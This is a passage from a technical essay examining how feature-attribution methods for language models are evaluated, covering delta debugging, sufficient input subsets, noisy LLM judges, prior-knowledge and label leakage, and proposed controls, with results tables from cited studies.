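The published procedure would find the smallest sufficient top-k set if adding words never made a set that is sufficient for the judge insufficient. Delta debugging, which software engineers use to shrink a program to a small version that still triggers a bug, relies on the same condition. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, call this condition monotonicity and say it may not hold in practice. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the descriptions AI agents use to select a skill, presents the method as one for monotone tests.

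*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) describes a weaker tendency, that larger subsets are generally more likely to be sufficient. This is probably true of the judge as well, but it isn't enough for a procedure that stops at the first exception, because a single confusing word such as "plays" can end the search.

For long prompts, a tester might use binary search, which tests the middle size and discards half of the remaining sizes each time. Binary search also relies on monotonicity. In the example, the tester would try four words first, see that the judge is wrong and conclude that the minimum is at least five. The tester would then try six and five words, find both sufficient and report five as the minimum without trying two or three.

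Binary search doesn't consistently measure the first-failure size. Suppose the judge is right at 7, 6, 4 and 3 words and wrong at 5, 2 and 1. Binary search tests four words (right), then two (wrong), then three (right), and returns 3, the size of the smallest sufficient top-k set. The first-failure size is 6. Which of the two sizes the search returns depends on whether it tests a size where the judge makes an isolated error, so an average over many prompts would mix the two quantities.

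Running the published procedure in the opposite direction fixes this. The tester starts with only the top-ranked word and adds words in order until the judge is right. The first success is by definition the smallest sufficient top-k set, even if the judge would fail again with more words. This takes at most n calls to the judge, and often fewer than the published procedure. In the example, it takes two calls, while removing words from the full prompt takes four.

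*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) used this direction with people as the judges. One annotator ranked the words of a story passage by how informative they were about its final word. A second annotator saw the words one at a time in that order and tried to guess the final word. The words shown before the correct guess became the human explanation. This procedure produced 107 explanations.

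### Sufficient input subsets

The problem of early stopping had a published solution six years before the answerability test. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, defined the sufficient input subset, or SIS, and gave an algorithm for finding one. Let f(x) be the model's score for a decision on input x, and let τ be the threshold that the score must reach for the model to make that decision. For a set of features S, let x_S be the input with only the features in S left in place and a neutral value, such as the average word embedding, in every other position. An SIS is a set S that meets two conditions:

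f(x_S) ≥ τ, and f(x_S′) < τ for every smaller set S′ inside S

The algorithm aims at this definition in two stages. The first, BackSelect, produces an order of removal:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Try removing each remaining feature in turn, and measure f each time.
3. Remove for good the feature whose loss leaves f highest.
4. Repeat until no features remain, recording the order.

The second stage, FindSIS, starts from the empty set and puts the features back in reverse order, beginning with the one BackSelect removed last. It stops as soon as f reaches τ.

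BackSelect continues after f falls below τ, because f can recover. Carter and colleagues warn against stopping at the first violation and illustrate the problem with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. As BackSelect removed pixels, the model's confidence fell below 0.7 and later rose above it again. Stopping at the first drop would have left a large part of the digit, but the full sweep found a much smaller set of pixels with a confidence of 0.704. The published procedure for the minimum top-k% makes the mistake that Carter and colleagues warn against.

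Carter and colleagues also ran FindSIS on rankings from Integrated Gradients, LIME and a perturbation method that masks one feature at a time. This gives the smallest sufficient top-k set for each ranking, so FindSIS already computed what the minimum top-k% should measure. These sets were significantly larger than those from BackSelect and contained many more unimportant features. When Carter and colleagues instead cut each ranking to the size of the SIS, the model's output on the kept features was often well below the threshold.

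BackSelect needs more calls than following a ranking, because it tests every possible removal at every step. For n words it makes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 calls, which is 28 for the basketball prompt and 630 for the 35-word prompt about the traveller in Japan. FindSIS can reuse the stored results.

Using BackSelect with a judge also requires a graded output. If the judge only returns a word that is either right or wrong, most removals will tie and the algorithm can't identify the least damaging one. Either the probability the judge assigns to the original answer or the judge's success rate over several runs would serve as f.

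### What the algorithm guarantees, and what nobody can compute

The SIS algorithm guarantees that the set it returns is minimal in the limited sense that removing any one feature takes f below τ. This is because when BackSelect held that set, it tried removing each feature and chose the removal that left f highest, which was still below τ. The set is also the smallest sufficient one among those that BackSelect held along the way.

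The algorithm follows only one path, so a smaller sufficient set can still exist. It may discard a word early that would have been enough together with one other. Without monotonicity, even the set it returns could contain a smaller sufficient set. For example, a judge might be right with three words, wrong with each of the three pairs, and right again with one of the words alone. Removing words one at a time would miss that single word unless the path reached it. The algorithm is therefore meant to satisfy the second condition in the definition, but its guarantee covers only single removals.

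Even the smallest sufficient top-k set can contain a token it doesn't need. In the ranking that started with "professionally", the top three words are sufficient, but they would still be sufficient without "professionally".

Finding the smallest sufficient subset with certainty means testing every combination of words. A seven-word prompt has 127 non-empty combinations, few enough to test. One search would work for every attribution method, since the result doesn't depend on a ranking. If all 1,208 Known facts prompts had seven words, the whole dataset would take about 153,000 calls. But the 35-word prompt has about 34 billion combinations.

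Theoretical results suggest that no efficient method can find the smallest sufficient set of tokens in every case. Vafa and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as inputs grow. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves a similar result for a common type of neural network, even when a fixed neutral value replaces the missing features. The problem is harder still if the decision has to survive every possible replacement. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest size.

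The judge test uses the easier notion of sufficiency, because it just leaves the other words out. "LeBron" and "sport" may be sufficient in this sense even if they don't determine the answer in every prompt that contains them. For example, "The sport LeBron James finds most boring is" contains both words but calls for a different answer. A small minimum therefore doesn't mean that the other words couldn't change the output.

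### How far attribution rankings are from the smallest subset

These proofs concern the worst case, and simple methods can do well on real prompts. Vafa and colleagues proposed a greedy search that starts with no tokens and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the original answer, until the model predicts that answer. If five of 35 tokens are enough, this takes 35 + 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 = 165 calls, about a quarter of BackSelect's 630. Carter and colleagues prefer to work backwards from the full prompt because some tokens matter only in combination, and a search that starts with none may miss them. The better choice depends on how many tokens the answer needs and how much they interact.

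Vafa and colleagues compared their search with six attribution rankings on the LongRA prompts. To find the smallest sufficient top-k set for each ranking, they added tokens in ranked order until the model gave its original answer. For 40 prompts, they also found the true minimum by exhaustive search. They tested sufficiency with the explained model itself, a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on incomplete text.

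| Order in which tokens were added | Average tokens needed | Multiple of the true minimum | Sets with no distractor tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| Last-layer attention | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13% |
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 | 12% |
| Input×Gradient | 38.0 | 7.4 | 1% |

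Even the best attribution ranking needed 2.6 times as many tokens as necessary, though the rankings could still be good near the top. Nearly all the sets contained the crucial word, such as "Japan". On the story passages, the first five tokens from all-layer attention agreed with the human explanations better than the first five from greedy search. But attention needed 48.7 tokens on average before the model gave its answer, compared with 17.9 for greedy search.

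The minimum is sensitive because it depends on the lowest-ranked necessary word. If a ranking puts four of five necessary words at the top and the fifth in 30th place, its minimum is 30, unless some other combination works first. A ranking that puts all five in places 26 to 30 has the same minimum, although it is far less informative. A tester can tell the two rankings apart by reporting the judge's result for every number of retained words instead of only the minimum.

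Most prompts can lose many tokens without changing the model's continuation. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) applied greedy pruning to ordinary text prompts averaging 39 tokens and removed an average of 23.8, or 61 percent, while keeping the continuation the same. An attribution method that needs most of a prompt to preserve the continuation has probably ranked some tokens badly, although the pruned prompt may make little sense to a person.

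### When a prompt contains the same evidence twice

Some prompts give the answer in more than one way. In "The 2020 Olympics took place in Japan's capital," the next word is "Tokyo". Suppose the judge can predict it from "2020" and "Olympics", or from "Japan's" and "capital", but needs both words of a pair. If the model being explained relies on the two pairs equally, all four words should get the same score, and tiny differences in their computed scores will decide their order.

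| Ranking | Top two words | Top three words | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Olympics, capital, Japan's | sufficient | sufficient | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 2020, capital, Olympics, Japan's | not sufficient | sufficient | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Both rankings describe the model equally well, yet one appears to need 50% more words. The gap grows with the amount of repeated evidence. If a prompt has m separate groups of g words, and each group is enough by itself, a ranking that completes one group first needs g words. A ranking that takes one word from each group in turn needs m(g − 1) + 1. With three groups of three words, the first ranking needs 3 words and the second needs 7.

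Tao and Xue list another condition of delta debugging, unambiguity, which requires that if two sets each pass the test, the words they share must also pass. The two Tokyo pairs share no words, so the condition fails. Changing the stopping rule can't fix this, because the smallest sufficient top-k sets actually differ in size.

Occlusion also has trouble with redundant evidence. Deleting "2020" alone barely lowers the probability of "Tokyo", because "Japan's capital" still supports it. Deleting any one of the other three words also has little effect. Occlusion may therefore give all four low scores and rank an unimportant word above them.

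BackSelect avoids this because it measures f again after each removal. Once it has removed "2020", "Olympics" is no longer useful and can go too, while removing "Japan's" or "capital" would now lower f a lot. It ends with an intact pair, which is the minimum of two tokens. Carter and colleagues then mask that set and run the algorithm again on the remaining features, until those can no longer reach the threshold. For the Olympics prompt this would return both pairs. In one beer review that their model rated highly for aroma, the search found three separate sets of words, each sufficient on its own. A list of such sets describes redundant evidence better than any single ranking, because a ranking has to put one piece of evidence first.

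### Random mistakes by the judge

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, and the published procedure stops after one wrong answer. Suppose the judge errs at random on 5 percent of calls even when the kept words are sufficient. The chance that it makes no errors over 20 removals is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. Nearly two-thirds of the searches would end too early, even with a perfect ranking.

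The effect is worse on long prompts, because they require more calls. If a prompt has n words and the judge needs the top m, the average number of words removed before the search ends is

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵐ

This sum cannot exceed 19, however long the prompt is. The table shows the result when the judge is right on the full prompt, always needs the same share of its words and always fails with fewer.

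| Words in the prompt | Words needed | True share | Average share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 29% | 39% |
| 35 | 10 | 29% | 61% |
| 70 | 20 | 29% | 75% |
| 350 | 100 | 29% | 95% |

An attribution method tested on long prompts would therefore look worse than one tested on short prompts, even if it ranked the words equally well. The procedure also shrinks differences between methods. If one method needs 10 words of a 70-word prompt and another needs 40 (14 and 57 percent), the procedure would report averages of 74 and 79 percent. The distortion is moderate for prompts as short as the basketball example, but on documents the procedure would mostly measure the judge's error rate.

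Adding words from the top has the opposite weakness. It can report too small a minimum, because it stops at the first success and the judge can be right by luck. If 20 words are necessary and the judge has a 5 percent chance of guessing the answer at each smaller size, the chance that it guesses correctly at least once across the 19 smaller sets is 62 percent.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used delta debugging to shorten a worked example that taught six language models to turn programming requests into logical expressions. To guard against lucky successes, they accepted a shorter version only if the model produced the right output twice. If the second run failed, they labelled the result flaky. In the 20-word case, this rule would cut the chance of a lucky minimum from 62 to about 5 percent if the errors are independent.

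The same rule would make the published procedure worse, because two correct answers in a row are harder to get than one. The chance of surviving 20 removals would fall from 36 to 13 percent. A majority vote over three runs raises that chance to 86 percent and lowers the chance of a lucky minimum to 13 percent. But repetition only helps with errors that vary from run to run. It won't help if a particular set of words misleads the judge every time, as "plays" did in the basketball example.

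### A minimum for one reader may not be enough for another

The smallest sufficient set also depends on the model. Carter and colleagues trained two different networks on the same task and found that a sufficient input subset (SIS) from one was typically insufficient for the other. Alfageeh and colleagues had more mixed results. They set output randomness as low as possible and tried each model's shortened example on the five other models. The other model produced usable output in 22 of the 30 combinations and matched its full-prompt output exactly in eight.

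The shortest examples tended to transfer worst. Llama-3.3-70B removed 87 percent of the characters, leaving about 29 tokens, and the other models averaged less than 50 percent accuracy with its shortened examples. Gemma 2 9B kept about 90 tokens, and the other models averaged 96.7 percent. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that a model which compresses too aggressively removes content that it can do without but other models still need. Llama-3.3-70B is also the judge in the answerability experiments, so some of the small minimums there may depend on its ability to infer missing content.

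## Does the judge answer from the kept tokens or from what it already knows?

A judge that fills in missing words is using its own knowledge. This is the main objection to both the answerability rate and the minimum top-k%. It has three premises:

1. The judge is a different model from the explained model, and a much stronger one.
2. The judge knows most of the facts that the prompts ask for.
3. The judge can therefore give the original answer from words that the explained model did not use.

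If all three are true, a correct answer from the judge is not evidence that the explained model relied on the kept words.

The first premise holds because Ghasemi Madani and colleagues deliberately chose a judge far larger than any of the explained models. The judge very probably knows the facts too, because the test includes only facts that a far smaller model gets right, but nobody has confirmed this because the published tables don't include the judge's success rate on full prompts.

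A judge that sees none of a sentence's words will rarely guess that it ends in "basketball", however much the judge knows. If it sees the word "LeBron", it needs almost no other words to do so. The kept words clearly matter, because the same judge does much better with the words kept by some methods than with those kept by others. It is still unclear whether the explained model used those words too.

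### What models can do with part of a question

Studies of multiple-choice tests show how well language models answer when most of the evidence is missing. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer choices without the question and tested them on three datasets. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 70B, which scored 58.5 percent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

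Memorised test answers did not explain how the models chose correctly without seeing the question. When Balepur and colleagues kept the question but made all four choices identical, left them blank or removed them, the models at best barely beat the baseline. Some of the success on HellaSwag may come from writing style, since people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. But the models could also infer the missing question. In one experiment, LLaMA-2 had to guess the question from the choices and then answer it. In 43 cases it reached the right choice through a question that one of the choices could answer, and 42 percent of those questions had the same meaning as the original.

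These are old models, and the larger ones tended to do better without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found that they recalled facts, eliminated choices and looked for patterns among the choices. In one case, a model picked the only item that did not belong in a kitchen, and it no longer succeeded when the correct answer was also a kitchen item.

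An answerability judge that receives "LeBron" and "sport" can reconstruct "LeBron James plays the sport of" and complete it. The attribution method then gets credit for a relation that it omitted and the judge supplied. A stronger judge is more likely to fill in such gaps, so replacing the 2025 judge with a current model would probably raise answerability rates even if the attributions did not improve.

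### Supporting an answer and causing it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes the objection more precise by distinguishing corroborative attributions, which identify sources that support an output, from contributive attributions, which identify sources that influenced the model to produce it. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A NASA fact sheet with that figure corroborates the answer even if the sheet wasn't in the model's training data. If the model learned the number from a badly written web page, that page contributed to the answer.

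The distinction between corroborating an answer and contributing to it was developed for external documents and training data, but it extends well to the words of a prompt. Suppose a model answers "basketball" whatever name comes before "professionally plays the sport of". If the name is "LeBron James", it corroborates the answer without having contributed to it. The rest of the prompt contributed to the answer but barely corroborates it.

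In Worledge and colleagues' framework, a scoring function v(z, s) measures how far source s is an attribution for output z. A corroborative score can check whether s entails z without involving the model, while a contributive score is counterfactual and depends on the model. The judge's verdict is corroborative because it depends on the kept words, the original answer and the judge. The explained model supplied the answer, and the attribution method may have used it to produce the ranking, but it does not help decide whether the words pass.

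Suppose Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B both complete a prompt correctly, and occlusion ranks the words differently for each. If the tester accidentally swaps the two rankings, the judge still receives the same two sets of words and has to match the same answer, so each set passes or fails as before. On prompts that both models get right, the test therefore cannot detect that an explanation belongs to the wrong model.

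### The reply that the test measures plausibility

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues introduced answerability as a plausibility metric and measured faithfulness separately, so they could defend the judge's use of prior knowledge. Human readers also bring their own knowledge to an explanation, so on this view a judge that recognises LeBron James is working as it should.

The reply is fair, but if we accept it, a high answerability rate is no evidence about how the explained model reached its answer, and can't help a developer who wants to know whether the model relies on names or on sentence patterns. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's faults. Readers are also unlikely to treat highlighted words as mere support for the answer. According to *Human Interpretation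 of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people often interpret attributions causally. They expect that changing a high-scoring word would change the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring one, so an attribution that only corroborates the answer would mislead them.

The paper also makes claims about more than plausibility in places. The caption for the minimum top-k% results equates a lower value with "higher attribution accuracy", which is a claim about the method rather than how a reader sees it.

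Even as a measure of plausibility, the test depends on which readers the judge represents. Most adults know what LeBron James does for a living, but far fewer could name the employer of a minor politician or the birthplace of a forgotten composer. A 70-billion-parameter model may have learned all of these facts. Its verdicts therefore represent those of an unusually well-informed reader, and a tester who cares about ordinary readers would have to compare them with some ordinary readers' verdicts.

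### What happened when researchers tested LLM simulators

Two studies from 2026 measured how much explanations help one language model predict another's outputs. Neither used the answerability test, so their numbers don't apply directly to it, but both found ways for the predicting model to succeed without learning much about the model it was predicting.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, September 2026) asked four language models to simulate text classifiers on six datasets, including film reviews, news topics and short biographies. In the fullest version, the simulator saw a task description with the class names, 20 example texts with the classifier's outputs, and explanations of the classifier. It then had to predict the classifier's output on 20 new texts, which came without explanations. Other versions left out the explanations, or both the explanations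 and the examples.

They chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A simulator that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with only the task description and class names, and no information about the classifier. Matching all of the classifier's correct outputs would contribute only 0.5, so these simulators must also have matched at least 40 percent of its errors (0.2/0.5). Perhaps the same ambiguous texts misled both models, or some of the datasets' labels were debatable.

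Explanations changed the simulators' scores little. For three of the four simulators, descriptions of concepts, which are patterns inside the classifier, generally added one to three points. Word attributions gave a statistically significant gain for only one simulator, and the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. In one comparison, one method described the "dentist" class with relevant words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class, but simulators scored 0.712 with both. The clearest gains came on a dataset with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own knowledge helps less.

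Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" keeps the simulator from solving the task directly, but it can also reward an explanation that only reveals the names. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation designed to give just the meaning of each label, for example that Class_1 is "surgeon", and nothing about why the classifier chose it. When the class names were visible, this explanation was only 0.002 better than no explanation. When they were hidden, it beat all six of the real concept methods. Its lead ranged from 0.022 over the best of them to 0.138 over no explanation.

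Poché and colleagues' simulators read the whole of each new text and could ignore the explanations, whereas the answerability judge sees only the kept words, so the finding that explanations add little doesn't carry over. The result with the empty explanation is more relevant, because it shows that an observer can reward a hint about the answer more than information about the model. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so a larger judge could behave differently.

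Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) used counterfactual simulation on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw the explained model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other, with or without an explanation of the first answer. Some explanations stated the sentence or word that an attribution method had ranked highest. Others were rationales that the explained model wrote, either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning beforehand. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer when an explanation was added. The last column repeats the Llama-3 test with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

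| Explanation | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3 8B, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 | +3.9 |
| Top-ranked word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 | +1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 | +17.9 |

Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini randomly chosen sentences for Llama-3. These added 4.5 points, and the top-ranked sentence added 12.4 points more than that. The attribution method's choice of sentence therefore mattered to the judge, but this doesn't show that the method found what the explained model relied on. The judge's prompts left out the passage, so a quoted sentence also supplied new facts. For example, a sentence about the engineer Arthur Woolf gives the date of an invention, which could help the judge answer a later question about that date regardless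 of what the explained model had used.

The answers in this dataset are phrases copied from the passage, so simply quoting the sentence that contains the model's answer might have done as well, without using the attribution scores. That would be a harder baseline to beat than a random sentence.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating knowledge of the task from knowledge of the model. They gave the judge one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama-3's reasoning improved the judge's predictions by 24.0 points for Llama-3 and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model produced the reasoning.

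### Label leakage

An explanation leaks the label when it reveals the answer without showing what led the model to it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case with images of handwritten digits. They studied an explanation method that trains two networks together. A selector takes the full image and picks the important pixels, and a predictor identifies the digit from those pixels alone. When the selector could pick only one pixel, the predictor was still right 96.0 percent of the time.

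One pixel cannot show the shape of a digit, but the selector had learned to recognise the digit and signal it by the position of the pixel it chose, and the predictor had learned this code. Jethani and colleagues exposed this with EVAL-X, an evaluator they trained separately on images with random pixels hidden, so that it could not learn the code. Its accuracy on the same single pixels was 11.4 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten digits.

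The answerability judge is independent in the same sense. Nobody trained it alongside an attribution method, so the two can't have learned a private code based on arbitrary words or positions. To keep it independent, a tester shouldn't train the judge on an attribution method's kept words, even to make it better at reading fragments. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that evaluators retrained on altered inputs can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed features.

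Independence doesn't stop leakage through ordinary meaning, though. Consider a rule that ranks each word of the prompt by its similarity to the answer:

score of word i = cosine similarity of e(word i) and e(answer)

Here e is an embedding from any off-the-shelf model, and cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For the answer "basketball", the rule might well keep "LeBron", "James", "sport" and "plays", which would be enough for the judge to answer. The rule uses the explained model's answer but no information about how the model produced it. The test allows this because every attribution method must be given the output it is explaining.

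Nobody seems to have tried this rule on the answerability test, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried a similar one on film reviews with EVAL-X in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They divided each word's frequency in reviews with the predicted label by its frequency in reviews with the other label, and kept the words with the highest ratios. They used nothing from the classifier except its predicted label.

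| Words kept | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The classifier was 92.5 percent accurate on full reviews. An evaluator designed to catch leakage therefore gave nearly full marks to explanations that contained no information about the classifier's reasoning.

Words such as "wonderful" are in the review and do support a positive label, so one could argue that this is hardly cheating. But a better judge won't solve the problem, because a judge given only the words and the answer cannot distinguish words that merely support the answer from words that also contributed to it.

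### Why correct answers hide the problem

The answerability test covers only prompts that the explained model completes correctly, so a judge that ignores the explained model and states the fact still gets full credit.

This filter removes 45 percent of the prompts for the smallest model and 28 percent for Llama 3 8B. An explanation would often be most useful for these prompts, because a developer usually wants to know why a model went wrong.

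Even if the evaluation includes the model's errors, a judge that knows the facts may penalise faithful attributions. Suppose a model completes "Serena Williams professionally plays the sport of" with "basketball", because it associates the surname Williams with basketball players. A faithful attribution keeps "Serena", "Williams", "plays" and "sport". The judge recognises the tennis player and answers "tennis", so the attribution fails. An unfaithful attribution keeps "professionally", "plays", "the" and "sport". Without the name, the judge has to guess a popular sport, and if it guesses "basketball", the attribution passes.

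The film-review results of Poché and colleagues suggest that this would happen often. Given only the class names, every simulator gave the true label for more than 90 percent of the reviews. The classifier was wrong on half the reviews, and simulators agreed with it on only 45 to 53 percent, about what one would expect if they ignored it. Telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it didn't help, and generally lowered scores across the datasets.

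Human judges have the same weakness. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises evaluations that compare attributions with the way people would solve the problem. With either kind of judge, testers should report correct and incorrect completions separately. If answerability is low for the incorrect ones, they should check how the judge does on the full prompts before blaming the attribution method.

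### Floor and ceiling

Two extra measurements put a rate in context. The floor is the judge's success rate with no prompt words, and the ceiling is its success rate with the full prompt. The instruction, the scoring rule and the prompts have to be the same in all three conditions. The rescaled rate is then

(rate − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the kept words are no better than nothing, and 1 means they are as good as the whole prompt. The value can fall outside this range, for example when the kept words mislead the judge. The numbers below are invented.

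| Test | Floor | Ceiling | Rate | Rescaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual prompts, large judge | 3% | 93% | 51% | 0.48 / 0.90 = 0.53 |
| Factual prompts, small judge | 2% | 66% | 36% | 0.34 / 0.64 = 0.53 |
| Questions with two listed answers | 50% | 95% | 75% | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 |

The large judge's rate is 15 points higher than the small judge's, but their rescaled rates are the same, so in relative terms the missing words don't reduce the small judge's rate any more than the large judge's. Most of the 75 percent rate in the bottom row comes from guessing, although it is much higher than the other two.

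However, rescaling can't change the order of attribution methods, because every method tested with the same judge and prompts has the same floor and ceiling. Rescaling doesn't remove leakage either. The floor for factual prompts is low because a judge given no words can't recognise the subject, but the objection is that the judge may answer from what it already knows once it sees a name. The floor and ceiling are useful for comparing judges or datasets, but leakage through the kept words needs other controls.

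### Controls for leakage and prior knowledge

The similarity rule above and the rule of keeping a prompt's least common words can both serve as keyword baselines, which are rankings that ignore how the explained model works. Suppose the similarity rule reaches 45 percent with the large judge in the table, which is 0.47 after rescaling. An attribution method at 0.53 would then improve on that baseline by only 0.06.

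This baseline shows how much of a published rate could come from corroboration alone. Comparing a method's score with it doesn't establish whether the method is faithful. A correct attribution for the model that outputs "basketball" after any name would lose to the baseline, and an unfaithful method could beat it by being better at finding helpful words.

Altering facts tests more directly whether the judge relies on prior knowledge. A tester could write "In this story, LeBron James is a famous cricketer. LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" and keep the prompt if the explained model answers "cricket". A judge that receives only "LeBron", "James", "plays" and "sport" will probably answer "basketball" from prior knowledge, so the attribution has to keep "cricketer" to pass. Invented people have a similar effect because the judge has no facts about them to recall. Poché and colleagues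 similarly recommend novel or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from what it learned in training.

The cricket prompt has a weakness of its own, because the similarity rule would also keep "cricketer". It takes a little more work to block both shortcuts:

"Everyone on the red team plays cricket. Everyone on the blue team plays tennis. Tarvo is on the blue team, so Tarvo plays"

The tester always shows the judge the words "cricket" and "tennis" and lets the attribution method choose among the others. Similarity to "tennis" gives little reason to keep "blue", and knowledge of real athletes doesn't help. The judge can score about 50 percent by guessing between the two sports, so rescaling is essential. This design tests how a model uses information in its prompt, so an attribution method that does well here may do worse when a model recalls a fact from training.

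Testers should also use several judges. When Hong and Roth changed the judge, the gain from the top-ranked sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. They ran the random-sentence comparison only with the original judge, so nobody knows whether the smaller gain beats chance. In the study by Poché and colleagues, one simulator in four reversed the result. If two judges with different knowledge rank the attribution methods in the same order, that order is less likely to reflect what one judge knows.

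Choosing judges from different developers makes sense because models from the same family may share training data and make the same guesses. The answerability judge is a Llama model, as are two of the six explained models, but the published rates are no higher for those two. Occlusion averages about 50 percent on the Llama models and 52 percent on the other four, while NOISER averages 39 and 48 percent. Each model had its own set of prompts, so this comparison is only a rough check for bias.

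## Is it better to give the kept tokens back to the model being explained?

ERASER's sufficiency measure runs the explained model itself on the kept tokens. This is still common practice, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines sufficiency the same way. The measure needs no judge, so a judge's extra knowledge can't inflate the result. Sufficiency can also change if a tester mistakenly swaps two models' rankings, an error the judge test cannot detect.

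The drawback is that language models learn from ordinary running text. "LeBron James plays sport" is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the model's training text. As a result, either outcome of the test has two possible explanations:

| Result on the kept words | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "basketball" becomes much less likely | The model needed the missing words | The model handles strange text badly |
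| "basketball" stays likely | The kept words carry the evidence | "basketball" is the model's default guess |

The default guess is a particular problem with large models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may ignore its input and complete the task from internal knowledge, in which case the tester learns little from masking words. Removing the judge therefore keeps the judge's knowledge out of the test, but the explained model may still answer from its own.

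### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how little text a model may need to keep its answer. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. They applied it to questions about a paragraph, questions about an image, and pairs of sentences that a model had to compare. They shortened only the question or the second sentence in each pair.

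The model still correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the reduced inputs had 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for the sentence pairs. However, on 200 paragraph questions that the model had answered correctly, human scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when people saw the reduced version.

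A good sufficiency score on nonsense can be a correct description of a bad model. In one example, the paragraph said where each of two football teams practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The procedure removed "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question meant, but the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence. Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the importance scores, because the model really was ignoring the name.

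Shorter fragments are harder to defend as explanations because a model may use the remaining words differently once others are gone. In another question, removing a single other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. If importance shifts that much, a model's success on a fragment is weak evidence of how it answered the full question.

Feng and colleagues attribute the confident answers to training that never taught the models to give low confidence on such inputs. When they trained the models further to be uncertain on reduced inputs, the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy, but the average for sentence pairs grew only from 1.5 to 2.2. These were small, single-task models from 2018, and they could still guess a lot from the intact paragraph, so the numbers don't carry over to current language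 models.

Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only 5 percent of the pixels in small photographs. Their classifiers were about as accurate on these pixels as on the full images, and slightly more confident. New classifiers trained only on such pixels also did well on test images, so the pixels held real information about the class even though they looked meaningless to people.

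That experiment also gives a reason to prefer testing subsets on the model being explained. One network classified its own 5 percent subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but three other networks reached only 26 to 29 percent on the same subsets. One of the three differed from the original only in its training run. Testing on a different model would have ruled out most of these subsets, although they were sufficient for the network they came from.

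### What a score on strange text depends on

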